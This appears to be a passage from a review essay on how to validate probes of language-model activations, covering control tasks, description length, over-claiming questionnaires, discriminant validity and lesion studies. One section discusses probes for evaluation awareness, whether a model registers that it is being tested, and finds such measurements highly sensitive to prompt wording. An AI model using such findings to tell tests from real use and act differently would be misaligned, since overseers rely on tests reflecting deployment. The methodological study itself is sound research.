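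$$H_q(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

A probe can have a low cross-entropy because the activations are informative or because the probe approximates the true probabilities well. Zhu and Rudzicz equate these with Hewitt and Liang's two explanations. If Pimentel and colleagues are right that the mutual information is the same at every layer, any difference in cross-entropy between layers must come from the equation's KL term, which they treat as estimation error. That term depends on the probe, the amount of training data and how the activations arrange their information.

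Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and gain are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe. They measure selectivity in cross-entropy, as the loss on the random labels $C$ minus the loss on the real ones. Applying the equation to both losses gives

$$I(T;R) - I(C;R) + H(C) - H(T) + \mathrm{KL}_C - \mathrm{KL}_T$$

If the random labels are independent of the activations, $I(C;R)$ is zero. Selectivity then equals $I(T;R)$ plus a constant and an error term equal to the difference between the two KL terms. The estimated gain has an error of the same form.

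But the labels in Hewitt and Liang's control are not independent of the activations. Once "run" has a random tag, the word determines the tag, and the activation determines the word. $I(C;R)$ therefore equals its maximum, $H(C)$, and the control loss reduces to $\mathrm{KL}_C$, which only reflects how well the probe learned the random tags. The proof applies to labels shuffled item by item, a control that almost every probe passes.

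The experimental support is also weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by both criteria. The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They call this high agreement because two rankings by the same criterion, one using accuracy and the other cross-entropy, had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. A more natural conclusion is that none of these rankings agreed much.

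### Usable information

Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. By that standard, an intercepted message in cipher reveals the enemy's plans just as fully as the plain text does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T) - H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$$

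$H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that predictors in the family $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve when given the activation, and $H_{\mathcal V}(T)$ is the lowest they can achieve without it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. For a more limited family, decrypting a message increases the usable information from roughly zero to a great deal. Processing can therefore create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality, and two layers with the same content can differ in how much of it a linear predictor could use. Xu and colleagues also prove that experimenters can estimate usable information reliably from a sample if the family is not too complex.

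This gives probing a target that is not trivially the same for every network. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that assigning every sentence a unique number would preserve all the mutual information in BERT's activations, yet the activations are clearly more useful than those numbers. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

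An experimenter can also restrict the family of probes too much. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) compared representations using probes of varying complexity. For part of speech, the simplest probes did best on vectors that only identify the word, so an experimenter who considered only simplicity would conclude that these vectors encode more grammar than BERT. This result is partly due to the task, since looking words up in the training data gives the right tag 86% of the time in English. On full sentence parsing, which depends much more on context, BERT beat fastText in four of five languages.

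Usable information helps with a question that selectivity left open, which is whether ELMo's second layer represents parts of speech better than its first. The second layer gave slightly lower part-of-speech accuracy but considerably higher selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that word identity was harder to read there. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by giving a linear probe both the word vector and the activation, then subtracting the performance of a probe that had only the word vector. The activation then only has to add what the word vector lacks. When they compared separate probes for activations and word vectors, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. With the combined input, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit therefore came from losing word identity, as Hewitt and Liang suspected. But it still did no better than the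 first layer, so its higher selectivity is not evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

Usable information depends on the best predictor in the family, even if finding that predictor takes a million labels. If the family includes large probes with hidden layers, a truth probe that learns its geography from training examples still counts as extracting usable information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) instead measure how much a learner can extract after a given number of examples. Their measure starts at zero and approaches usable information, or mutual information for a flexible enough learner, as the data grows. It can also be negative. With very little data, the learner overfit to BERT's large vectors and did worse than if it had ignored them. The two write that Pimentel's earlier position, which this work revises,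 had not adequately accounted for the amount of data.

### Counting bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures effort directly. In its setup, Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability $q$ takes only $-\log_2 q$ bits to send, so a good probe shortens the message. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the code must also include the bits needed to convey it.

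In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She and Bob agree on a design and a training procedure, and Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, they both train the same probe on everything sent so far and use it to encode the next block. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at items $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

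where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items.

Suppose there are 16 statements about cities. The real labels say whether each statement is true, and the control labels say whether it matches a random pairing of cities with countries. If the activations have a clear truth direction, a few examples are enough to find it, while the random pairings have to be learned city by city. With made-up probabilities, the codes might look like this:

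| Statements | Real labels: probability of correct label | Bits | Control labels: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (no probe yet) | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 5–8 | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Total | | 5.9 | | 10.6 |

Even if both probes end up equally accurate, reaching 0.95 after training on all 16 statements, the control labels take almost twice as many bits to encode.

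In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then the labels:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) + \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{w\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_w(y_j\mid h_j)}\right]$$

$w$ stands for the probe's weights, $\alpha$ is a distribution over them that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution over them after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the weights. A weight that doesn't need to be precise can have a wide distribution, so it takes few bits to send. The second term is the number of bits needed to send the labels once Bob has the probe.

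Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control, using a probe with two hidden layers. Each cell gives the real task first and the control second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
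| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On the first layer, the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the random tags took more than five times as many bits as the real ones. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags, yet their code was much longer. The variational method also prunes unneeded units from the probe. On the first layer, it left 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across probe settings. On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, while the codes for the real tags were shorter in all ten.

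But part of the gap between real and random tags is guaranteed, because random tags have no pattern and any code must convey a separate tag for each word type, no matter how good the activations are. Changing the activations while keeping the labels fixed is more informative. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones, the online code for dependency labels grew from 74 to 106 kilobits on the first layer, while accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 90.3%. The online and variational codes do not always agree. For judging whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter on the untrained second layer than on the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), but the online code was longer (65 against 55).

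Description length also depends on the size of the dataset. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) compare two representations for predicting whether a hidden subset of a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a noisy copy of the label and the other is the raw string. The noisy copy gives a shorter code when there are few examples, but the raw string gives a shorter one once there are enough examples to work out the subset. If the labels are not perfectly predictable, the code keeps growing as more data is added, even after the probe has nothing left to learn.

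To fix this, Whitney and colleagues subtract the lowest achievable loss from the code length of each label, leaving what they call the surplus description length. That loss is usually unknown, so *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses the trained model's test loss instead. In the example with 16 statements, a final probability of 0.95 would mean a loss of 0.07 bits per label, or 1.2 bits in total. Subtracting this total leaves 4.7 bits for the real labels and 9.4 for the control. Another problem with the variational code is that it depends on the distribution $\alpha$. Pimentel and colleagues warn in *Pareto Probing* that an experimenter can choose $\alpha$ to favour almost any probe.

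### Whether only the probe can learn a control task

Hewitt and Liang write that, by construction, only the probe itself can learn a control task. If so, accuracy on the control task should be about the same whatever network the activations come from. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and on a copy with all its weights reset at random. They used two ordinary probes and a method with no separate classifier. In this method, GPT-2 receives a sentence followed by one of its words, and has to produce a symbol that stands for the word's tag. The only trained part is a prefix of 200 artificial tokens placed in front of the text. The accuracies, in percent, were:

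| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: random tags | Selectivity | Untrained: real tags | Untrained: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Accuracy on the random tags dropped with all three methods, and with prompting it fell almost to the 6.6% achieved by always guessing the most common tag. Prompting therefore looks like the worst of the three methods when judged by selectivity, but the best when judged by the untrained network, because it learned almost nothing there. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on both the activations and the probe. They trained each method for only one pass through the data, so some of the drop may reflect slower learning, but that would also be an effect of the activations.

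Hewitt and Liang are right that no network could have encoded the random tags in advance, but a probe can only look up a word's tag if the activation makes the word easy to identify. This also explains why their untrained baseline gave the opposite result to Li and colleagues'. A linear probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on the untrained context layer, 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second. The baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors, so words remained easy to identify, whereas Li and colleagues randomised the whole network.

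### How to read a selectivity figure

Selectivity rises whenever words become harder to recognise, provided that accuracy on the real task doesn't fall, even if the network represents grammar no better than before. Barez and colleagues' claim that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property is therefore too strong, as is Aduah and Meyer's claim that selectivity isolates the contribution of the model's linguistic knowledge. Low selectivity doesn't show that the property is missing either. On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe was far more selective than the one with a hidden layer, although both predicted parts of speech almost equally well.

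Selectivity is most useful for choosing between equally accurate probes on the same activations, as Hewitt and Liang did. Comparing layers or networks is riskier because word identity may be easier to read from one than from another. Experimenters who make such comparisons should at least report control accuracy separately, and can use conditional probing to account for word identity. Small differences also take more data to detect than one might expect. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that the theoretical bound on sampling error is twice as wide for a real-minus-control difference as for a single accuracy.

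A positive score also does not rule out shortcuts other than the one the control imitates. All 50 of the main probes that Mehrafarin and Konstas trained outperformed the within-position control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen, but they could still be detecting how easy each question is.

Description length has the same limitation. If a small probe can quickly learn to predict the truth labels from plausible wording, the code will be short even if the network doesn't represent truth.

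## Control items and discriminant evidence from psychological testing

A psychological questionnaire can give consistent scores that predict what they should, even if those scores come from something other than the trait its designers wanted to measure. Control items and discriminant evidence are two of the methods psychologists use to detect this problem, and both can also be used to test probes.

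### Invented names in a list of real ones

The simplest way to measure general knowledge is to ask people what they have heard of, but some people claim more than they know. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, dealt with this by giving students 150 names and terms to rate from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The items covered ten subjects, from historical names to consumer products, and the researchers had made up three in every 15. These control items looked plausible, but knowledge could not help anyone recognise them because they didn't exist.

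Suppose Anna and Ben each see a shorter list of 40 real names and 10 invented ones, and both claim to know 30 of the real names. If we counted only the real names, they would seem equally knowledgeable. But Anna also claims to know 5 of the invented names, while Ben claims to know only 1.

Signal detection theory turns these counts into separate measures of knowledge and of readiness to claim. It assumes that every name produces some sense of familiarity, which follows a normal distribution with the same spread for real and invented names. A person claims every name whose familiarity exceeds a personal cut-off. Let $H$ be the share of real names claimed (hits), $F$ the share of invented names claimed (false alarms), and $z$ the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal distribution. Then

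$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The accuracy measure $d'$ is the distance between the average familiarity of real names and that of invented names. The bias measure $b$ is higher for people who claim more of everything. (It is the standard index $c$ with its sign reversed, as Paulhus and colleagues use it.)

| | $H$ | $F$ | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $d'$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
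| Anna | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Ben | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.67 | −1.28 | 1.96 | −0.30 |

Under the same assumptions, the probability that a random real name feels more familiar than a random invented one is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations back into a share. This probability is an AUROC, and it is 0.68 for Anna and 0.92 for Ben. Ten invented names give only a rough estimate. If Ben had claimed to know one more of them, his $d'$ would have fallen to 1.52. Paulhus and colleagues used 30 invented items and averaged over the six possible cut-offs on their rating scale.

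The 137 students in their main sample claimed at least slight familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. Accuracy predicted scores on an IQ test (standardised regression coefficient 0.52) but had no significant relation to narcissism. Bias predicted narcissism (0.35) and only weakly predicted IQ (0.17). For comparison, Paulhus and Harms (2004) report that self-report measures of intelligence rarely have a validity above 0.25 among college students. In a further experiment, warning students that some items did not exist reduced their claims, but the more narcissistic students still claimed more than the others.

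The evidence for the bias measure is weaker than this suggests. In a large community sample, *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?* (2016) found no relation between bias and other measures of how far people overrate themselves, apart from a modest link between one version of the index and narcissism. Bias was instead related, sometimes strongly, to careless responding, since someone who ticks boxes without reading will also claim to know invented names. Control items can therefore show that part of a score doesn't come from knowledge, but identifying its source takes other evidence.

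### The same probe or a new one

Invented names and the random labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task test different things, although neither has a fact behind it. Anna responds to the invented names with the same knowledge, habits and cut-off that she applies to the real ones, so her answers show how this test works on her. The equivalent of a control task would be to give her made-up facts to study and then see how many she had learned. That would measure her memory, not whether she bluffs on questionnaires.

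A control task trains a new probe, so its result is the same for all probes with the same design and activations, whatever direction each one learned. To test one particular direction, the experimenter can run control items through the finished probe with its weights $w$ frozen.

The direct analogue of an invented name is a statement about which there is no fact to know. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested probes on statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", along with true and false statements about real cities. Other statements paired drugs with the conditions they treat, or words with their definitions. To invent names, the researchers counted how often each short sequence of letters follows another in real names, then generated new names with the same statistics. From 500 invented city names, they removed those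 that appeared in a geographical database, which left 310, and then those with a near match in a web search, which left 219.

A binary truth probe scores every statement, so it has no equivalent of the "never heard of it" answer on a questionnaire. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore used conformal prediction to decide when a score counts as no answer. This method uses a separate set of true and false statements to work out which scores are typical enough of each label that the correct label is included at least 90% of the time. If a new statement's score is typical of exactly one label, the statement gets that label. If the score is typical of both or neither, the statement counts as "neither true nor false".

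A probe that responded only to truth should have put statements about invented cities in this middle region. A probe based on the difference between average activations on the thirteenth layer of Llama-3-8B separated true from false statements about real cities well, but it confidently labelled most statements about invented cities true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained three types of probe only on true and false statements, and this error was common for all three across 16 models.

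They conclude that these probes rely on spurious proxies for truth. That is plausible, but the result doesn't quite establish it. Training on real cities doesn't push a probe to give statements about invented cities intermediate scores, so scores along a direction could reflect truth for familiar places and still shift for unfamiliar names. One could also argue that a statement about a nonexistent city is false. In that case, its negation should score as true, which experimenters can check because the dataset includes negated statements. The safer conclusion is that a confident score from such a probe doesn't show that the network has learned the fact, just as Anna's claim to know a name doesn't show that she has heard of it.

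Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call their criterion "selectivity" and list control tasks as a similar idea, although their test does not retrain probes on random labels. Their solution is to retrain on all three kinds of statement, and the resulting three-way probes did much better. But once the invented entities are in the training data, they no longer serve as control items. The probe can learn to recognise names that the network has never seen, so the third signal the researchers describe, distinct from true and false, may largely be unfamiliarity.

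A follow-up gives some reason to suspect this. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added statements about well-known fictional places such as Bikini Bottom. They estimated familiarity from the probability that models assigned to the last part of each statement. True statements were the most familiar on average, followed by false ones, fictional ones and those about invented entities. Familiarity therefore varies with the labels. They then retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, and measured the share of true statements that lost that label. The median was below 2% for cities and below 8% for word definitions. This retraining is closer to a control task than to a control item. It shows that a linear probe can learn to include an arbitrary new category while still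 classifying most true statements as true, but it doesn't show how the original probe treats that category.

Control items also need the same format as the real items. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a probe fitted to plain statements still ranked true statements above false ones when they appeared in a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 on Qwen 3 8B. However, the scores as a whole had shifted, so the paper reports differences between scores instead of their absolute values. Such a shift alone could move an invented statement in a new format across the cut-off. The same caution applies to another finding by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, that a probe fitted to final tokens gave confident labels to words such as "the" and "city" before the sentence had stated anything. In one example, the label changed from false at the full stop to true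 at a later question mark. These results are a good reason not to use such a probe on running text, but they are weaker evidence about what the probe detects in the position it was trained on.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

Control items work when the experimenter can construct an item about which there is nothing to know. Often, though, the worry is that the score follows a nuisance attribute. Psychologists treat this as a question of construct validity, a term that Cronbach and Meehl explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait, or construct, that its designers intend. Researchers can't observe a trait such as depression directly and compare it with the score, so they have to rely on several kinds of indirect evidence.

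Campbell and Fiske (1959) distinguished two kinds of validity evidence. Convergent evidence shows that different ways of measuring the same trait agree, while discriminant evidence shows that the score does not track a different trait. They proposed putting both in one table of correlations, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For example, researchers might measure depression and anxiety, each by questionnaire and by interview. If the depression questionnaire correlates at 0.5 with the depression interview but at 0.7 with the anxiety questionnaire, its scores may reflect general distress, or how people fill in questionnaires, more than depression.

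Depression and anxiety often occur together, so even a perfect measure of depression would correlate with anxiety. Discriminant evidence should therefore not require zero correlation. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts the outcomes it should better than one it should not. On university admissions data, the test established this with respect to gender but not race. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) sets a stricter requirement for probes by requiring that the score not depend on the other construct once the target is held fixed.

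### Two perfect probes

Let $T$ be 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and let $N$ be 1 if the wording is plausible and 0 if it isn't. Klein compares two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + aN, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

With $a = 0.4$, they come out as follows:

| Statement | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| True, plausible wording | 1 | 1.4 |
| True, implausible wording | 1 | 1.0 |
| False, plausible wording | 0 | 0.4 |
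| False, implausible wording | 0 | 0.0 |

Under $s_2$, every true statement scores at least 1 and every false one at most $a$, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore rank all true statements above all false ones and have an AUROC of 1. But changing only the wording shifts $s_2$ by $a$ and leaves $s_1$ unchanged.

A score can predict truth better than plausibility and still depend on plausibility, so comparing the two is not enough. If the four kinds of statement are equally common, $s_2$ ranks true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 1, and plausible statements above implausible ones with an AUROC of only 0.75. But with truth held fixed, the dependence is obvious. Among true statements, $s_2$ separates plausible from implausible wording perfectly, while $s_1$ is at chance.

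Random-label controls cannot distinguish these probes. Suppose both scores come from linear probes on the same activations. The probes have the same accuracy on the real labels and the same control accuracy, so their selectivity is identical. Shuffling the labels item by item doesn't distinguish them either, because it reduces every probe to chance accuracy.

Real scores are noisy, and noise can make the ordinary accuracy test favour the wrong probe. Suppose both scores have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and wording matches truth 90% of the time. When they match, the gap between true and false statements is $1 + a$ under $s_2$ and 1 under $s_1$. The AUROC on held-out data from the same source is then about 0.997 for $s_2$ and 0.991 for $s_1$, so an experimenter who picks the most accurate probe will pick the one that mixes in plausibility. $s_2$ does worse only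 in conflict cases, where true statements have implausible wording and false ones have plausible wording. In those cases its gap shrinks to $1 - a$ and its AUROC drops to 0.92, while that of $s_1$ remains at 0.99.

### Changing only the nuisance

Klein measured how far this happens in practice by editing texts so that only the nuisance attribute changes. The measure of nuisance sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\text{mean change in score when an edit flips } N \text{ but not } T}{\text{mean gap in score between the two classes of } T}$$

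The sign is positive if the score moves in the direction expected from the training data, and the gap in the denominator comes from data in which $T$ and $N$ are uncorrelated. For $s_2$, the ratio is exactly $a$. A value of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and a value of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target would.

The study covers four pairs of target and nuisance. For restaurant reviews, the target is the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance is their opinion of the food. For short biographies, the target is whether the person is a surgeon or a nurse, and the nuisance is gender. The other two use Amazon reviews, with negative sentiment as the target and either negation or first-person wording as the nuisance.

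Human writers had already produced the edited restaurant reviews. A language model made the other edits, swapping pronouns, gendered nouns and first names in the biographies, or replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" in a product review. Two language models then judged the edits, but were not told which text was the original or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both accepted it, which left 41% of the restaurant edits and 93% of the gender edits. Since any edit might change a score a little, Klein also made placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically moved the score by 1% to 6% of the gap between classes.

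Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes per setting to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using three fitting methods at seven depths. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the target in 90% of the training texts. The table includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen: best AUROC | Qwen: nuisance sensitivity | Gemma: best AUROC | Gemma: nuisance sensitivity |
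|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.979 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.998 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.994 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative review | First person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.994 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In Qwen, 65 of the 70 probes for occupation were equivalent in accuracy to the best, which was almost perfect. Changing the gender in a biography moved some of these probes' scores by 9% of the gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores, and others by 42%. On restaurant reviews, rewriting only the part about the food could move the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Accuracy did not reliably predict which probes were affected. Among reasonably accurate probes, its rank correlation with sensitivity to these irrelevant changes ranged from −0.61 to 0.38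 depending on the setting.

Klein also tested edits that changed the opinion of the service. All the most accurate restaurant probes responded strongly, moving by 84% to 119% of the gap, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89. A strong response to the target therefore did not show whether a probe was also sensitive to food. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the probes all had convergent evidence but differed in discriminant evidence.

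### Where the sensitivity comes from

When Klein tested two nuisances on Amazon reviews, the correlation in the probe's training data mattered more than any natural connection between the nuisance and sentiment. In the original data, negation occurs in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Klein sampled the training data so that each nuisance matched sentiment 90% of the time. The median sensitivity was then 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person wording and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation, despite negation's stronger association with sentiment in the original data.

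Balancing the training data to remove that correlation mostly removed the effect. The average shift for the most accurate probes was then within 0.08 of zero on the biographies and both sets of Amazon edits. On restaurant reviews, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 in Qwen, but these averages hide shifts in opposite directions. Individual scores in Qwen still typically moved by 0.25 when the opinion of the food changed, although the median net shift was only 0.07. The directions for food and service are also fairly well aligned in the activations (with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 is the same direction), so a probe that takes the difference between class averages will pick up some of the food direction even from balanced data.

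For a truth probe, the equivalent precaution is to train on plain and negated statements together, because plausible wording goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. An experimenter could then test the probe by replacing Paris with a little-known French town in a statement such as "Paris is in France", which makes the statement less familiar without changing whether it is true.

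Klein shows that an experimenter who cannot balance the training data or produce good edits can still choose a better probe by using labels for the nuisance on a development set. The experimenter selects the probe with the highest AUROC on conflict cases, such as male nurses and female surgeons, rather than the highest overall AUROC. In Qwen, this lowered the sensitivity of the occupation probe from 0.22 to 0.13 and that of the service probe from 0.69 to 0.54, and reduced AUROC by 0.001 and 0.012. Adding candidate probes trained after the nuisance directions were removed lowered sensitivity further, to 0.03 and 0.34. On negation, where the default probe was already insensitive, the selection made little difference.

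Klein treats conflict accuracy as a stress test rather than a measure of validity, because a score of $-N$ also ranks conflict cases perfectly, although it contains no information about the target beyond its reversed correlation. The test is useful for choosing among probes that are already accurate overall, and it can expose serious failures. In an additional dataset of online comments, the most accurate toxicity probes had a conflict AUROC below 0.5, meaning that they tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Klein reports this only in an appendix because the judges rejected most of the edits in that dataset, although the conflict result does not depend on the edits.

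The quality of the edits is the main limitation elsewhere too. On restaurant reviews, where human labels were available, 94% of the accepted edits were correct, but the judges also rejected half of the correct edits, so the accepted ones may be unrepresentative. Two other language models judged 12% to 22% of a sample of accepted negation edits to be wrong, for instance because the opinion had become stronger or weaker. Rankings of the probes hardly changed under different filters, so the comparison between probes is more reliable than the exact figures, especially for restaurant reviews. The study also covers only linear probes on two medium-sized models, and each setting tests only a nuisance that Klein had already identified, so a probe that ignores gender could still respond to the prestige of a person's university.

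### Wording as a nuisance

Some nuisances are easy to overlook because they come from the experimenter's own materials. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers usually build these probes from the difference in average activation between prompts that announce a test and prompts that resemble ordinary use. They score each model by how well this direction separates a standard set of test-like and ordinary texts. If a study uses only one wording for each side, any other difference between the two wordings is a nuisance that, in Klein's terms, matches the target 100% of the time.

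Published studies disagree about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six descriptions of ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and wrapped the same task text in each. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. In one case, changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from 0.94 to −0.82. Correlations over four models are normally too noisy to interpret, but the trend for a given wording was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the scoring texts. In two other model families, the correlation was also positive for some wordings and negative for others.

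The directions varied in the same way. Two directions built from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, whereas directions built from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37. The wordings are supposed to be slightly different methods of measuring one concept, so the low cosine between them is a failure of convergent evidence. Differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Much more came from changes in the models' ranking from one wording to another, which is why adding more test items barely helps. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would take about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and that no number would be enough if they differ only as much as his own measurements imply.

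The texts used for scoring have a confound of their own, because most of the test-like ones are artificial multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also rebuilt one published study's directions after randomly reversing which half of each prompt pair counted as the test, which removes any consistent meaning from the direction. The resulting scores were 70% to 116% of the published ones. These random labels gave a realistic baseline for a score that takes the best of many layers. But they could not have revealed the effect of wording, which appeared only when Noël built the same probe from different prompts.

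The models may still have a representation of being tested, because Noël's conclusion is about the measurement. That conclusion may well extend to truth probes and other probes built from a single contrast between prompts. The variance estimates come mainly from four models. They changed considerably in the other model families, although the share of variance due to the model remained small.

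## Double dissociation in neuropsychology and what it licenses

A truth probe could pass all of these tests and still find something that the network never uses, so experimenters also need to lesion the network. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects thought and behaviour, have long had to interpret the effects of lesions, and the evidence they have traditionally valued most is the double dissociation.

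### Teuber's argument

Damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight. In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber asked what it would take to show that this part of the brain serves vision in particular, and Davies (2010) reconstructs his argument in *Double Dissociation*. If the ability to tell things apart by touch survives the damage, the result is a single dissociation. Teuber thought this was too weak, because the temporal lobes might serve both senses, with the visual task more vulnerable to damage.

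Karl Lashley's experiments on rats had shown how this could happen. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than about 15% of the cortex, whichever part it was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore fail on the complex maze and manage the simpler one, although the two mazes don't depend on different parts of its brain.

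Teuber proposed looking for damage elsewhere with the opposite effect. In his definition of a double dissociation, patient A, whose temporal lobes are damaged, performs normally on touch but poorly on vision, while patient B, whose damage is in a different place, shows the reverse. If vision were just the more fragile ability, damage bad enough to impair B's touch should have impaired B's vision too. The results also suggest that vision doesn't depend on the area B has lost, and that touch doesn't depend on the temporal lobes. Teuber called this pattern "what is needed for conclusive proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, though he later defended the argument as a pragmatic one.

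From the 1960s, researchers in cognitive neuropsychology adapted the argument to study the organisation of the mind rather than the brain. They usually drop the requirement that the damage be in different places, and they infer separate mental components, or modules, instead of separate brain regions. An early example is the contrast between two memory patients, HM and KF. After surgery on his temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet learned pairs of words normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he said such a patient was theoretically impossible. According to the dominant theory at the time, information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so KF's long-term memory should have failed as well.

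### Two patients reading aloud

The usual rules of English spelling would make "pint" rhyme with "mint", so readers can't rely on them for irregular words. They also can't look up an invented word such as "slint" in memory. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients who each had trouble with only one of these kinds of word. KT read every regular word and non-word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

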